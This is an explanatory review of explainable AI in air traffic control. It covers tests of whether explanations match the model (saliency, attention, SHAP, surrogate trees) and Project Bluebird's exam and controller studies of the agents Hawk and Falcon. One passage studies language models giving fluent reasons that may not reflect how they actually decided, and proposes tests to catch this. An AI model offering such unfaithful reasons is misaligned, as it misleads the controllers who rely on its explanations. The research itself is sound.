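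The preference is easy to understand, because a model can use inputs that don't help a controller. Suppose it predicts a 25-minute delay, and a chart attributes 10 minutes to a late inbound aircraft, 9 to the hour and 6 to the day of the week. The controller can check on the aircraft but can't do anything about the hour or the day. The message "Inbound aircraft late" is shorter and more relevant to the job.

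However, that message would mislead a controller who learned that the inbound aircraft had made up its lost time. They would expect no delay, but the model would still predict about 15 minutes. "10 min: inbound aircraft late. 15 min: usual for Friday evening" is nearly as short and shows how much of the delay would remain.

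## Testing whether an explanation matches the model: learned vectoring policies

An explanation that controllers like can still be wrong about the software, as the message "Inbound aircraft late" would have been. Controllers can't find such an error by reading the explanation more carefully, but developers can test for it by changing the traffic, rerunning the program and checking whether its advice changes as the explanation implies. These tests matter most when a program has learned its policy (its rule for choosing an action) from data or by trial and reward, because nobody wrote down the reasons for it. The air traffic studies that propose explanations for learned models have mostly left these tests to future work.

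### One aircraft and a no-fly zone

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a program on a deliberately simple vectoring task. A single simulated aircraft starts at the top of a square 40 nautical miles across and has to reach a point at the bottom. A circular no-fly zone in the middle, with a radius of 5 nautical miles, blocks the direct route. At each step, the program turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps it on its heading. There is no other traffic, so the program doesn't have to maintain separation.

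The program learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. It gained up to 200 points for reaching the target and lost 200 for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the square and 2 for moving away from the target. A neural network called a deep Q-network learned to estimate the total future reward of each action, written Q. The network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The program then takes the action with the highest Q.

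To explain these choices, Mehmeti and colleagues drew a saliency map, in this case a bar chart with one bar per input. The height of each bar shows how quickly the highest Q changes when that input changes:

saliency of input i = |∂Q_max / ∂sᵢ|

The researchers examined one flight of 315 steps. The bars for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, and the target's bars dominated after that. They interpret this as the program's priorities shifting from safety to reaching its goal.

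That is plausible, but the bars measure what affects the estimated reward, and an input can have a large effect on the reward without affecting the turn. Suppose that near the target the estimates are

Q(left) = 150 − 3D + 0.5h

Q(right) = 150 − 3D − 0.5h

where D is the distance to the target in nautical miles and h is how many degrees to the right of the target the aircraft is pointing. The bar for D would be six times as tall as the bar for h. But D changes both estimates equally, so the choice between left and right depends on h alone. A chart of the difference between the two estimates would show this.

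The inputs also cause problems. The target never moves, so the aircraft's coordinates already determine its distance from the target. The bar for distance therefore shows the effect of changing the distance while the aircraft stays where it is, which can't happen. The zone never moves either, so a program that had memorised a curved path around the middle of the square would do just as well in training, and tall bars for the zone's coordinates are no evidence that the program would avoid a zone anywhere else.

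Moving the zone 5 miles and rerunning the program would have tested this directly. Mehmeti and colleagues did not run this or any other test of faithfulness, and they did not show the charts to controllers. They call the work preliminary and plan to add counterfactual explanations. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) applies saliency maps and other methods to learned conflict resolution, which is closer to a controller's job.

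### Mallard's record of its own decisions

The saliency map plays no part in the decision, so deleting the code that draws it would not change the aircraft's path. By contrast, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a program that produces its reasons as it decides. Mallard uses rules that reflect controllers' expertise, rather than a learned policy, to manage en-route traffic on fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side.

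Mallard starts with an efficient plan for each flight and simulates the next hour, allowing for wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come into conflict, it classifies the conflict by their vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. It then traces the conflict to the segment of each plan in force at that moment. For each class of conflict it has a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or descending one of them. It replaces the faulty segments with the first remedy and simulates the whole sector again. If this creates a new conflict, it handles that one the same way, applying up to three remedies in a row. If it still has no safe plan, it goes back and tries the next remedy on the list. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

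Mallard's decision depends on the plan segments and the ranked remedies, so a record of them is faithful by construction. An instructor could replay the record and see that Mallard first tried a lane change, which created a conflict with a third aircraft, and then chose a descent. Falcon, another program from the British research project Bluebird, works on a similar principle. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), Falcon plans jointly for an aircraft and the others that constrain it, and highlights those same aircraft on the screen.

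A summary of a faithful record can still be wrong. Mallard may discard a lane change because it found no complete plan within three remedies, or skip it because an earlier remedy had already moved the aircraft the other way. Summarizing either case as "lane change unsafe" would be wrong. Describing the chosen plan as the "shortest safe route" would also be wrong, because the program stops at the first safe plan and a later one might be shorter. The record doesn't show why one remedy ranks above another, which is a matter of expert opinion, or whether the simulation contains an error.

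For live work, Kent and colleagues propose a display that shows the planned paths and the next instructions, and gives the reasons only if the controller asks. This is close to what controllers requested in interviews. The researchers have discussed the logic with British controllers and run early tests on a few simple scenarios, but have not yet evaluated the displays with controllers.

### Attention scores at Incheon

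Attention scores are harder to classify, because the model calculates with them but their interpretation as reasons comes from people. Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, used them to explain arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea. Their model gives no advice. It learned from four months of surveillance data to predict where aircraft in the terminal area will fly next. For each aircraft i, it calculates a weight for every aircraft j, including i itself, and uses the weights to combine information about them:

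aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here **q**, **k** and **v** are lists of numbers that the model derives from each aircraft's recent path, and d is the length of **k**. The weights for each aircraft add up to 1. Chai and colleagues take a high aᵢⱼ to mean that aircraft j strongly influences aircraft i.

Their example covers five minutes of arrivals on 14 March 2023. At first, the model's weights for aircraft AC3 are highest on AC2, the aircraft ahead of it. Then a controller gives AC8, which is arriving from the west, a short cut that puts it ahead of AC3 in the landing order. The weight on AC8 rises sharply, which matches what a controller would expect to matter.

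However, an aircraft's contribution to the output depends on its value as well as its weight. Suppose, treating **v** as a single number, that AC8 has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, while AC2 has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. AC8 then contributes 0.07 to the output and AC2 contributes 0.4, but a display of attention scores would highlight AC8. Also, because the weights must add up to 1, the model has to assign them even when no other aircraft affects the prediction.

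In the same group's follow-up, *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025), the model predicted landing times at Incheon with an average error of 38 seconds, against 56 for the next best method. It calculates attention in three successive layers, and the weights are harder to interpret because they differ between layers. For flight KAL690, the first layer puts most of the weight on the flight itself, while the second puts a high weight on ABL748, which isn't next to KAL690 in the landing order. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model was accounting for a possible detour by ABL748. But the first layer has already mixed information between aircraft, so the information the second layer takes from ABL748 may partly concern other flights.

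Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability of the scores is an open question, and Kim and colleagues propose comparing the scores with controllers' eye movements. That comparison would test their plausibility. Even if controllers looked at AC8 just as its weight rose, the prediction for AC3 might not depend on AC8. To find out, the researchers would have to delete AC8 from the input and run the model again.

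### How SHAP and LIME divide the credit

SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for explaining a model's output after the event, and they work on almost any model. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among players. It imagines revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, and gives each input credit for the change in the output when its turn comes. Since the change depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

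credit of input i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs already revealed, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only those. But the model needs a value for every input, including those not yet revealed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common ways to fill the gaps. One takes values from other recorded cases regardless of the revealed inputs, while the other takes only values that occur together with the revealed inputs.

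The choice can determine whether the explanation is true. The earlier program, which turns every eastbound aircraft right, outputs 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left. Suppose that half the recorded conflicts involve an eastbound aircraft, and that another aircraft is on the left in 80 per cent of those conflicts but only 20 per cent of the rest. Today A is eastbound and C is on its left.

| | Gaps filled from any case | Gaps filled from matching cases |
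|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only C revealed | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Output with only A's direction revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to A's direction | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Credit to C | 0 | 0.15 |

With matching cases, C receives 30 per cent of the credit for the turn because its presence makes it likely that A is eastbound, even though the program would have advised the turn without C. Filling the gaps from any case avoids this mistake but can create impossible traffic. In the no-fly-zone task, it could place the aircraft both at its starting point and 2 miles from the target, and a network's output for such an input means very little.

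LIME makes random changes to the situation, records the model's output each time and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to small changes. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how large the changes are. Suppose another program turns A right whenever C is within 10 miles of the path to the left, and C is now 4 miles from it. If LIME moves C by up to 3 miles, the advice never changes and C's position gets a coefficient of zero. If LIME moves C by up to 10 miles, the advice sometimes changes and C's position gets a substantial coefficient.

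This helps explain why such methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that anyone who reports such an explanation should also report the assumptions behind it.

### Trees that imitate a policy

A surrogate decision tree, like the one that imitated the delay program in TAPAS, is another explanation made afterwards. People can follow the tree's branches, for example from "conflict within five minutes" to "A eastbound" to "turn right". But the branches show how the tree produces its output, and the tree may be cruder than the policy.

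*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example from a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree's commands closely matched the original network's when both received the same recorded situations. But when the tree controlled the cart itself, it switched rapidly between hard pushes in opposite directions, while the network made fine, continuous adjustments. Someone who knew only the tree would misunderstand how the network behaves over time. If the tree replaced the network, its branches would be the actual reasons for each command, but it would control the cart less well.

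### Changing the cited factor

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the factor it cites and run the model again. For an advised heading, the procedure could be:

1. Save the traffic situation, the advice and the program's score for each alternative.
2. Write down how the advice or the scores should change if the explanation is right.
3. Change only the cited factor, and update anything that depends on it.
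4. Run the program again and compare the result with the prediction.
5. Repeat the test with a factor that the explanation does not cite, and in many other situations.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version of this test for learned policies. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the policy's performance drops, then remove the others and expect little change. Performance is a poor measure for advisories, though, because a left turn and a right turn can be equally safe, as with the two crossing aircraft. Removing an input could then reverse the advice without lowering performance. Recording whether the advised turn changed is a better measure.

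The landing sequence in which the heavy aircraft H goes last shows how the test works and how it can fail to rule out a false explanation. If H becomes a medium, every gap is 75 seconds, and putting H first ends the sequence at 150 seconds instead of 170. H moves to the front, and if ties go to the earlier arrival, the order returns to first come, first served. H's wake category therefore affected its place. But the false explanation, that H goes last to protect the others from its wake, predicts the same result. The earlier test of delaying the two mediums does distinguish the explanations. The test's designer has to look for a change for which the rival explanations predict different results.

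Kim and colleagues could run a similar test on their landing-time model because wake category is one of its inputs. If the model has learned the wake rules, relabelling a heavy aircraft as a medium should bring forward the predicted landing time of an aircraft close behind it.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause. Suppose aircraft C and D each block the left turn. Deleting either one leaves the advice unchanged because the other still blocks the turn, so their effect shows only when both are deleted.

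Deleting an aircraft can also leave traces of it in other aircraft's paths. The Incheon models receive recent flight paths, so if a controller has already turned AC3 to make room for AC8, deleting AC8 leaves a bend in AC3's path with no visible cause. A fairer test would start before the controller reacted to AC8.

Some models give a slightly different answer on every run. *What Do They See?* (2026) accounts for this when testing driving programs that plan a path from a camera image. The researchers erase one object from the image and compare the whole set of planned paths before and after, because two single paths could differ by chance. They measure the average shift along the path and the shift at its end. The same method would suit a vectoring program that proposes a range of paths.

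Explanations can do poorly when checked in this way. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effect of altering each feature. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. This doesn't show how SHAP would perform on a vectoring policy, but an explanation with the same weakness might correctly identify aircraft C as important and still be wrong about whether C made the policy more likely to choose a left turn or a right one.

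A faithful explanation can also look wrong to an expert. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the paths of road vehicles. Removing the vehicles that human labellers had marked as irrelevant still changed one model's prediction error by an average of 12.7 per cent. A driver might reject an explanation that cited one of these vehicles, but the fault would lie with the model. Before dismissing an explanation that cites a distant aircraft, a developer should remove that aircraft from the input and check whether the model's output changes.

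### Randomising the model

Another test checks whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. The developer keeps the traffic and the explanation method the same but replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, then compares the new explanation with the old one. If they look alike, the pattern must come from the traffic or the method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a well-known 2018 paper cited by Jost and colleagues, found that many saliency methods picked out the edges in an image regardless of what the network had learned.

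To apply the test to the no-fly-zone program, a developer would give the network random weights, feed it the same 315 positions and redraw the bars. If the zone's bars still peaked between steps 150 and 200, the peak would not be evidence of the program's priorities. Mallard has no learned weights, but a developer could shuffle its list of remedies and check that the record changes along with the decisions. An explanation can pass the test and still describe the model incorrectly, because the test checks only whether the explanation depends on the model. In the example with two Q formulas, the misleading saliency of distance could easily pass, since random weights would produce different bars.

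A milder version is to retrain the same model from a different random start. Jost and colleagues did this five times and asked which surrounding vehicles improved each model's predictions. A single model gave consistent answers across repeated runs, but the retrained models agreed with each other little more than they would by chance. The explanations may all have been faithful, because the models may have learned to rely on different vehicles. For a vectoring program, an explanation method tested on one version might then be misleading on the next, even with the same design and training data, so developers would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

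### Measuring agreement where conflicts occur

The usual test for a surrogate is to count how often it chooses the same action as the policy. *ReShap* (2026) defines this as

fidelity = (states in which both choose the same action) / (all states tested)

where a state is one snapshot of the situation. The weakness of this measure for air traffic control is that conflicts are rare. Suppose a tree agrees with a vectoring policy in 97 per cent of 10,000 states, of which 200 contain a conflict:

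| States | Number | Same action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 9,800 | 9,620 | 98.2% |
| Conflict | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

The tree mispredicts the policy's action in most of the states where a controller would want an explanation. If the policy issues a turn in every conflict state and in no other, a tree with the single rule "never turn" would score 98 per cent, which is better than the tree in the table. Overall agreement would have to reach 99.8 per cent to guarantee at least 90 per cent agreement in the conflict states.

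Developers should therefore report agreement in conflict states separately. They should also report how many conflicts those states come from, because 200 states might be 20 successive snapshots of each of ten conflicts. Other averages have the same weakness. *ORCAID* (2026), for instance, evaluates its rule-based surrogates by their average error and how much reward they earn compared with the original policy.

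The result also depends on where the states come from. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) compares two policies that differ only in the random start of their training. On 5,000 states from one policy's runs, that policy split almost evenly between two actions, while the other chose the same action in all but six. On states from the other policy's runs, the pattern reversed. A surrogate tested only on traffic that the vectoring policy has handled could similarly fail to match the policy once a controller changes an advisory and creates a situation the policy would have avoided. In the same study, policies with overlapping written rules agreed on only 51.4 per cent of actions, probably because each rule covered a wide range of states.

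Even high agreement in the right states doesn't show that the tree bases its turns on the same thing as the program. The program might turn A right whenever A is eastbound, while the tree turns A right whenever there is another aircraft on its left. If there were an aircraft on the left in 97 per cent of eastbound conflicts and 3 per cent of the others, the two would agree 97 per cent of the time. The developer would discover the mistake by deleting that aircraft from the eastbound conflicts and running both again, because only the program would still turn A right.

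### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write reasons in a controller's vocabulary, which makes an unfaithful explanation more convincing. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models act as the controller for a light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay. The models reliably matched the form of controllers' speech but were less reliable on its content. One model answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward. The study tested radio messages rather than explanations, but a model that can sound like a controller without making the right decision can probably also give a controller's reasons for a decision it reached some other way.

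Ratings of such text don't show whether it matches the model. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that checks readbacks, in which pilots repeat an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. A language model explains each verdict, and two other language models rate the explanation. One of them, GPT-5.3, gave average scores of 4.66 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.24 for completeness. The raters received the instruction, the readback, the verdict and the explanation, so they could judge whether the explanation fitted the messages but not whether it described how the system had reached its verdict. That may be enough for readbacks, because a controller who said "flight level 330" and heard "350" should correct the pilot however the software noticed the error. But the reason for an advised heading is harder to check against the traffic, and the controller may rely on it when judging the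 next advisory.

Changing the cited factor can also test written reasons. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with their own explanations, notes that a model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful. It describes a test in which researchers alter the factors cited as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If a language model advises a right turn and gives aircraft C as the reason, a developer would delete C from the traffic description and ask again.

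*Why2Speak* (2026) adds a test of whether the model uses its written reasoning. The researchers let a model that decides when to intervene finish its reasoning, cut the reasoning short, or replace it with neutral filler, and then compare the decisions. If a vectoring model still advised a right turn after a page of filler, the sentence about C would have had no effect on the choice. If it changed its advice, the text would have mattered, but the developer would still need to delete C to find out whether the model was responding to the traffic.

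*Why2Speak* also tries to train models to depend on their reasoning. A correct decision earns 1.3 points instead of 1 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. The earlier decision must have been wrong, so the bonus rewards a model for being wrong halfway through its reasoning. This could be a problem in air traffic control, where a busy controller may want the answer before the model has finished reasoning.

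## Checking explanations against expert judgement: Project Bluebird

Deleting an aircraft and rerunning a program can show whether that aircraft affected the advice, but not whether it should have. An explanation can be faithful to a program that bases its advice on the wrong traffic, and it takes someone who knows the job to notice. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has sought such expert judgement in two studies, both using simulated en-route traffic. In one, instructors graded the project's programs, which the researchers call agents, by standards adapted from those for trainees. In the other, controllers watched the agents work and commented on the parts of the agents' reasoning shown on the display.

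### Two agents and an exam for trainees

Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, reading training material and discussing practice runs with instructors. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising level. Hawk decides on one instruction at a time and doesn't plan beyond it.

Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points, each with an altitude. An evolutionary algorithm, similar in principle to the one in ARTIMATION, varies the points to search for paths that are safe and efficient and that bring every aircraft to its agreed exit.

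To judge the agents, Carvell and colleagues adapted the Area Basic course, which all new NATS trainees take. It lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Of the six competencies the course covers, the researchers kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and left out communication and human factors, such as a student's attitude to training. Coordination means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and altitude.

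Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden. In the exam, each agent controlled traffic for three runs of 30 minutes while an instructor watched. The instructor wrote a report on each run and marked each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and rated each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor examines every mark below "fully achieved" and usually forgives an isolated slip but not a repeated error. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency.

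If the simulated aircraft flew differently from those at the college, a conflict that the exercise's designers intended might never occur, and the exam would be a poor test. The researchers therefore used their own simulator to replay trainees' recorded instructions. In the three exam exercises, the average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. At least 92 per cent of the aircraft stayed within the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet.

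The simulator can also score an agent automatically, for example by counting losses of separation or estimating fuel use. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe these measures but acknowledge that they don't fully capture whether the agent's intentions are appropriate, so they want controllers to judge the agents too.

### How far the instructors agree

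An instructor's mark is more useful if another instructor would have given a similar one. Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently different experts score the same performance. Carvell and colleagues reported two statistics for it, based on 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. At least seven instructors independently scored each run.

Spearman's rho compares two instructors. Each instructor's scores put the n runs in order, and d is the difference between a run's two ranks:

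ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula needs a correction for tied scores, which are common on a four-point scale. Suppose two instructors rank five runs the same way, except that their second and fourth places are swapped. The differences in rank are 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. The average in the Bluebird test was 0.59, so a typical pair of instructors agreed about as well as these two.

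Kendall's W compares all m instructors at once. It adds up the ranks that each run received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

If all the instructors agree, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. The more they disagree, the closer together the totals are and the lower W is. W was 0.64 for the Bluebird instructors.

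W adds little to the average rho because, without ties, it can be calculated directly from it. W equals (1 + (m − 1)ρ̄)/m, where m is the number of instructors and ρ̄ is the average rho between pairs. For seven instructors with an average of 0.59, this gives 0.65. By the same formula, seven instructors marking at random would have a W of about 0.14, not 0. Carvell and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the scores many times. The real figures were far above the shuffled ones, so chance doesn't explain the agreement.

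Agreement at this level is moderate, and an exam run has only one instructor, so a mark of "partly" instead of "mostly" may depend on who was watching. A fault that appears in three written reports is better evidence than a single mark. Averaging marks across instructors would also be more reliable. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average marks of seven instructors would correlate at about 0.91 with those of another seven. The instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees, even though an agent may control traffic in ways that no trainee would, which could have made agents harder to mark.

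### Separation maintained but not ensured

Neither agent passed. The assessor gave these ratings in January 2025, and again in August after the developers had revised Hawk:

| Agent and month | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

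Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a requirement for every plan. It did worse than Hawk at controlling because it tends to look for highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that the course teaches. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS adds that one agent was too slow for the exam. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned, and its long-term planning suffered. The agent was probably Falcon, since Hawk plans only one instruction at a time. A controller looking at the agent's planned paths would not have known about this limit unless the display showed how far ahead the agent had planned.

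Hawk improved because its developers acted on the assessor's comments. In January it had failed to get three aircraft to their exit altitudes, and its plans seemed short-term. The developers made it detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. Both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

The safety ratings reflect the assessor's complaint that the agents had not *ensured* separation, although neither lost it in any exercise. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

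The earlier example of the crossing aircraft shows the difference. A is flying east and B north, and both will reach the point where their paths cross in five minutes. This time B is level at 32,000 feet, and A is at 30,000 and wants to climb to 34,000. If A starts now and climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above B in three minutes, about a minute and a half before they come within 5 nautical miles of each other. An agent that relies on this prediction will clear A to climb, and usually nothing will go wrong. But if the pilot starts a minute late and A climbs at only 800 feet a minute, it will be only about 850 feet above B when they come within 5 miles. The fail-safe method is to stop A's climb at 31,000 feet until the two have passed, or to turn one of them before A climbs. They will then stay separated even if A climbs slowly or the radio fails.

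If both aircraft perform as predicted, a count of lost separations can't distinguish the two methods. An explanation could also make the risky one sound safe. "A will be 1,000 feet above B with 90 seconds to spare" would be a faithful account of the agent's prediction, but the controller also needs to know what happens if the prediction is wrong. Kent and colleagues designed Mallard, a Bluebird agent, to check its plans against slow pilot responses and lost radio contact, so it should handle wrong predictions better. Carvell and colleagues intend to test it when it is ready.

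### Which aircraft matter to the agent

The exam tests what an agent does, not its reasons. To study the reasons, Procter and colleagues had controllers think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled its "relevant aircraft", the others that constrain what can safely and efficiently be done with it. The display also listed the agent's recent instructions and, with Falcon, drew the planned paths.

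Relevant aircraft seem a natural choice for an explanation because controllers already sort traffic by relevance. For *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness* (1998), Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues paused a simulation and asked eleven experienced en-route controllers what they remembered. The controllers recalled the positions of nearly all aircraft about equally well, but they recalled altitudes better for aircraft converging at the same level than for aircraft that would never conflict with others. The researchers suggest that controllers use position to decide which aircraft are important, then remember more about those. However, when one aircraft in a conflicting pair was climbing, the controllers remembered the pair's altitudes no better than those of irrelevant aircraft, which doesn't fit this account.

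Hawk and Falcon choose their relevant aircraft differently. Hawk includes any aircraft that poses a risk of losing separation with the selected one. Falcon first finds the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the other aircraft this path affects. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those, and plans for the whole group together. Falcon's list can therefore include an aircraft that never comes near the selected one, because that aircraft limits where a third can go.

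In one case, Hawk had flagged an aircraft, which the controllers called TomJet, because a faster one was behind it. The second aircraft was 12 knots faster, a difference one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate the gap closes by one nautical mile every five minutes, so two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile separation minimum. The controllers concluded that TomJet had never been relevant and that Hawk was too cautious about catch-ups. The display had revealed a fault in the agent, which a developer could correct by stopping it from flagging catch-ups too slow to matter within the sector.

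The controllers had less success with aircraft AKK8. Hawk had been vectoring it, and they thought it could have gone back to its own navigation, but they couldn't work out why Hawk kept it on a heading. Circles are poorly suited to this question because the controllers wanted to know why Hawk had not given an instruction. A message such as "AKK8 stays on heading until clear of B" would have answered it. If no aircraft was the cause, a message naming the rule responsible would have helped the developers find the fault.

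Falcon's planned paths gave the controllers more information but were harder to read. One controller said that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, whereas Falcon also showed its planned response involving all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". The paths are hard to read partly because Falcon plans for several aircraft together. If Falcon leaves aircraft A on course because aircraft B will turn in four minutes, A's path looks dangerous until the controller also finds B's turn. Hawk's display is simpler partly because Hawk has no long-term plan to show.

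The controllers also lost confidence when an agent repeated a mistake. One described becoming increasingly negative as an agent again failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may still not trust a transparent and safe agent if its work falls below their standards. The exam results suggest that the controllers had good reason for their reaction.

Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They don't report how many controllers took part or how often the circles were right, so the study shows what kinds of fault such a display can reveal but not how common they are.

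### How controllers learn where a tool goes wrong

Controllers already work with tools that make mistakes. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two British operations rooms and spoke to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college. One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another estimated that a tool was right 90 per cent of the time and said they knew when to be careful with the rest. These figures are impressions, and the two controllers may have had different tools in mind.

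Procter and Rouncefield describe trust in a tool as having contours, because a controller relies on the tool in some situations and not in others. Controllers learn these contours from experience and from colleagues. Members of a watch, a group that shares the same shifts, exchange tips about the tools. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), one controller remembers being nervous when a conflict alert system arrived, but soon learning to recognise the few situations in which it was wrong.

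Similarly, Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers use shortcuts and unspoken agreements with colleagues whose style they know well. With a newly qualified colleague, they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly, relying at first on the training and tests the colleague has passed. When using a tool, they watch for situations that have caused trouble before, use what they know of how it works, and compare it with other tools when in doubt. They are trained never to rely on tools alone.

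An agent that passed the Basic course would be like a trainee who had passed a first exam and still had much to prove. But controllers would probably find it harder to learn when to trust the agent than when to trust a conflict alert. A controller who ignores a false alert soon sees the two aircraft pass safely, but one who accepts an advised heading never sees what would have happened on another. Many headings are usually safe, so a good result reveals little about the agent's reasons. A list of relevant aircraft helps because the controller can check it every time, before the outcome is known. A software update could also change when the agent can be trusted, and controllers would have to learn this again.

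### Scoring a list of relevant aircraft

Comments such as the one about TomJet are useful to a developer, but they don't show whether a new version of the agent gives better explanations than the old one. That requires a score, and researchers often don't use one. *From Time Series to State* (2026), for instance, presents a model that predicts traffic flow and shows how much attention the model pays to each aircraft. It concludes from the pattern that the interactions "might be consistent with realistic air traffic control dynamics". Kim and colleagues likewise relied mainly on two examples that looked sensible.

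Experts could list the relevant aircraft themselves, and the agent's list could be scored against theirs. No formula could replace the experts, since *AirTrafficGen* (2025), a study of how to generate practice traffic, notes that relevance depends on the controller's judgement, the sector and the wider situation. The experts should write their lists before they see the agent's. The controllers in the Bluebird study saw the circles first, which makes it easy to object to a wrong circle but also to overlook a relevant aircraft that has no circle.

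Kumbhar, Lyu and Borst used lists of this kind in *Determining Flight Complexity and Relevance* (2024). Five controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace, looked at 36 still radar pictures and marked the flights relevant to one about to enter the sector. The researchers tuned a filter to make the same choices. It checks whether two flights' altitudes overlap, whether their paths converge or cross, and how close they will come. The filter matched the controllers best when it considered both the flights' current direction and their planned routes. It is meant to fade irrelevant flights on the radar, but the controllers' lists could also be used to score an agent.

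Two numbers describe how well an agent's list matches the experts':

precision = aircraft on both lists / aircraft on the agent's list

recall = aircraft on both lists / aircraft on the experts' list

Suppose that for one flight the agent flags aircraft A, B, C and D, and the experts list A, B and E. Two aircraft are on both lists, so precision is 2/4, or 50 per cent, and recall is 2/3, or 67 per cent. C and D are false alarms, and E is an omission.

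An omission should usually cost more. A controller can dismiss C after a few seconds' thought, but nothing on the display prompts a look at E. One common way to combine the numbers counts an omission as four false alarms:

score = 5 × matches / (5 × matches + 4 × omissions + false alarms)

The agent in the example scores 10/16, or 0.63. Removing C and D would raise this to 0.71, while adding E would raise it to 0.88. However, if there were 12 other aircraft in the sector and the agent flagged them all, it would have three matches and nine false alarms, and would still score 0.63. Such a display would be useless, so developers should also report precision and recall separately. False alarms make extra work for controllers, as they did for those who had to weed out spurious alerts.

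Some omissions are also worse than others. Hauß, Gauss and Eyferth dealt with a similar problem in measuring what controllers remembered about traffic by having experts watch a replay and rate the relevance of each piece of information. The measure weighted by these ratings rose under one way of working, while a standard measure fell, so weighting can reverse a conclusion. If the experts in the example gave A and B a weight of 1 and E a weight of 3, recall would fall from 67 per cent to 40 per cent.

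The experts also have to answer the same question as the agent. If they list only the aircraft that could come too close to the selected one, they will leave out those that Falcon includes because they block a third aircraft. Falcon's score would then drop because these aircraft would count as false alarms, even though including them is both faithful and sensible. A fairer question would be "Which aircraft limit what you can do with this one?"

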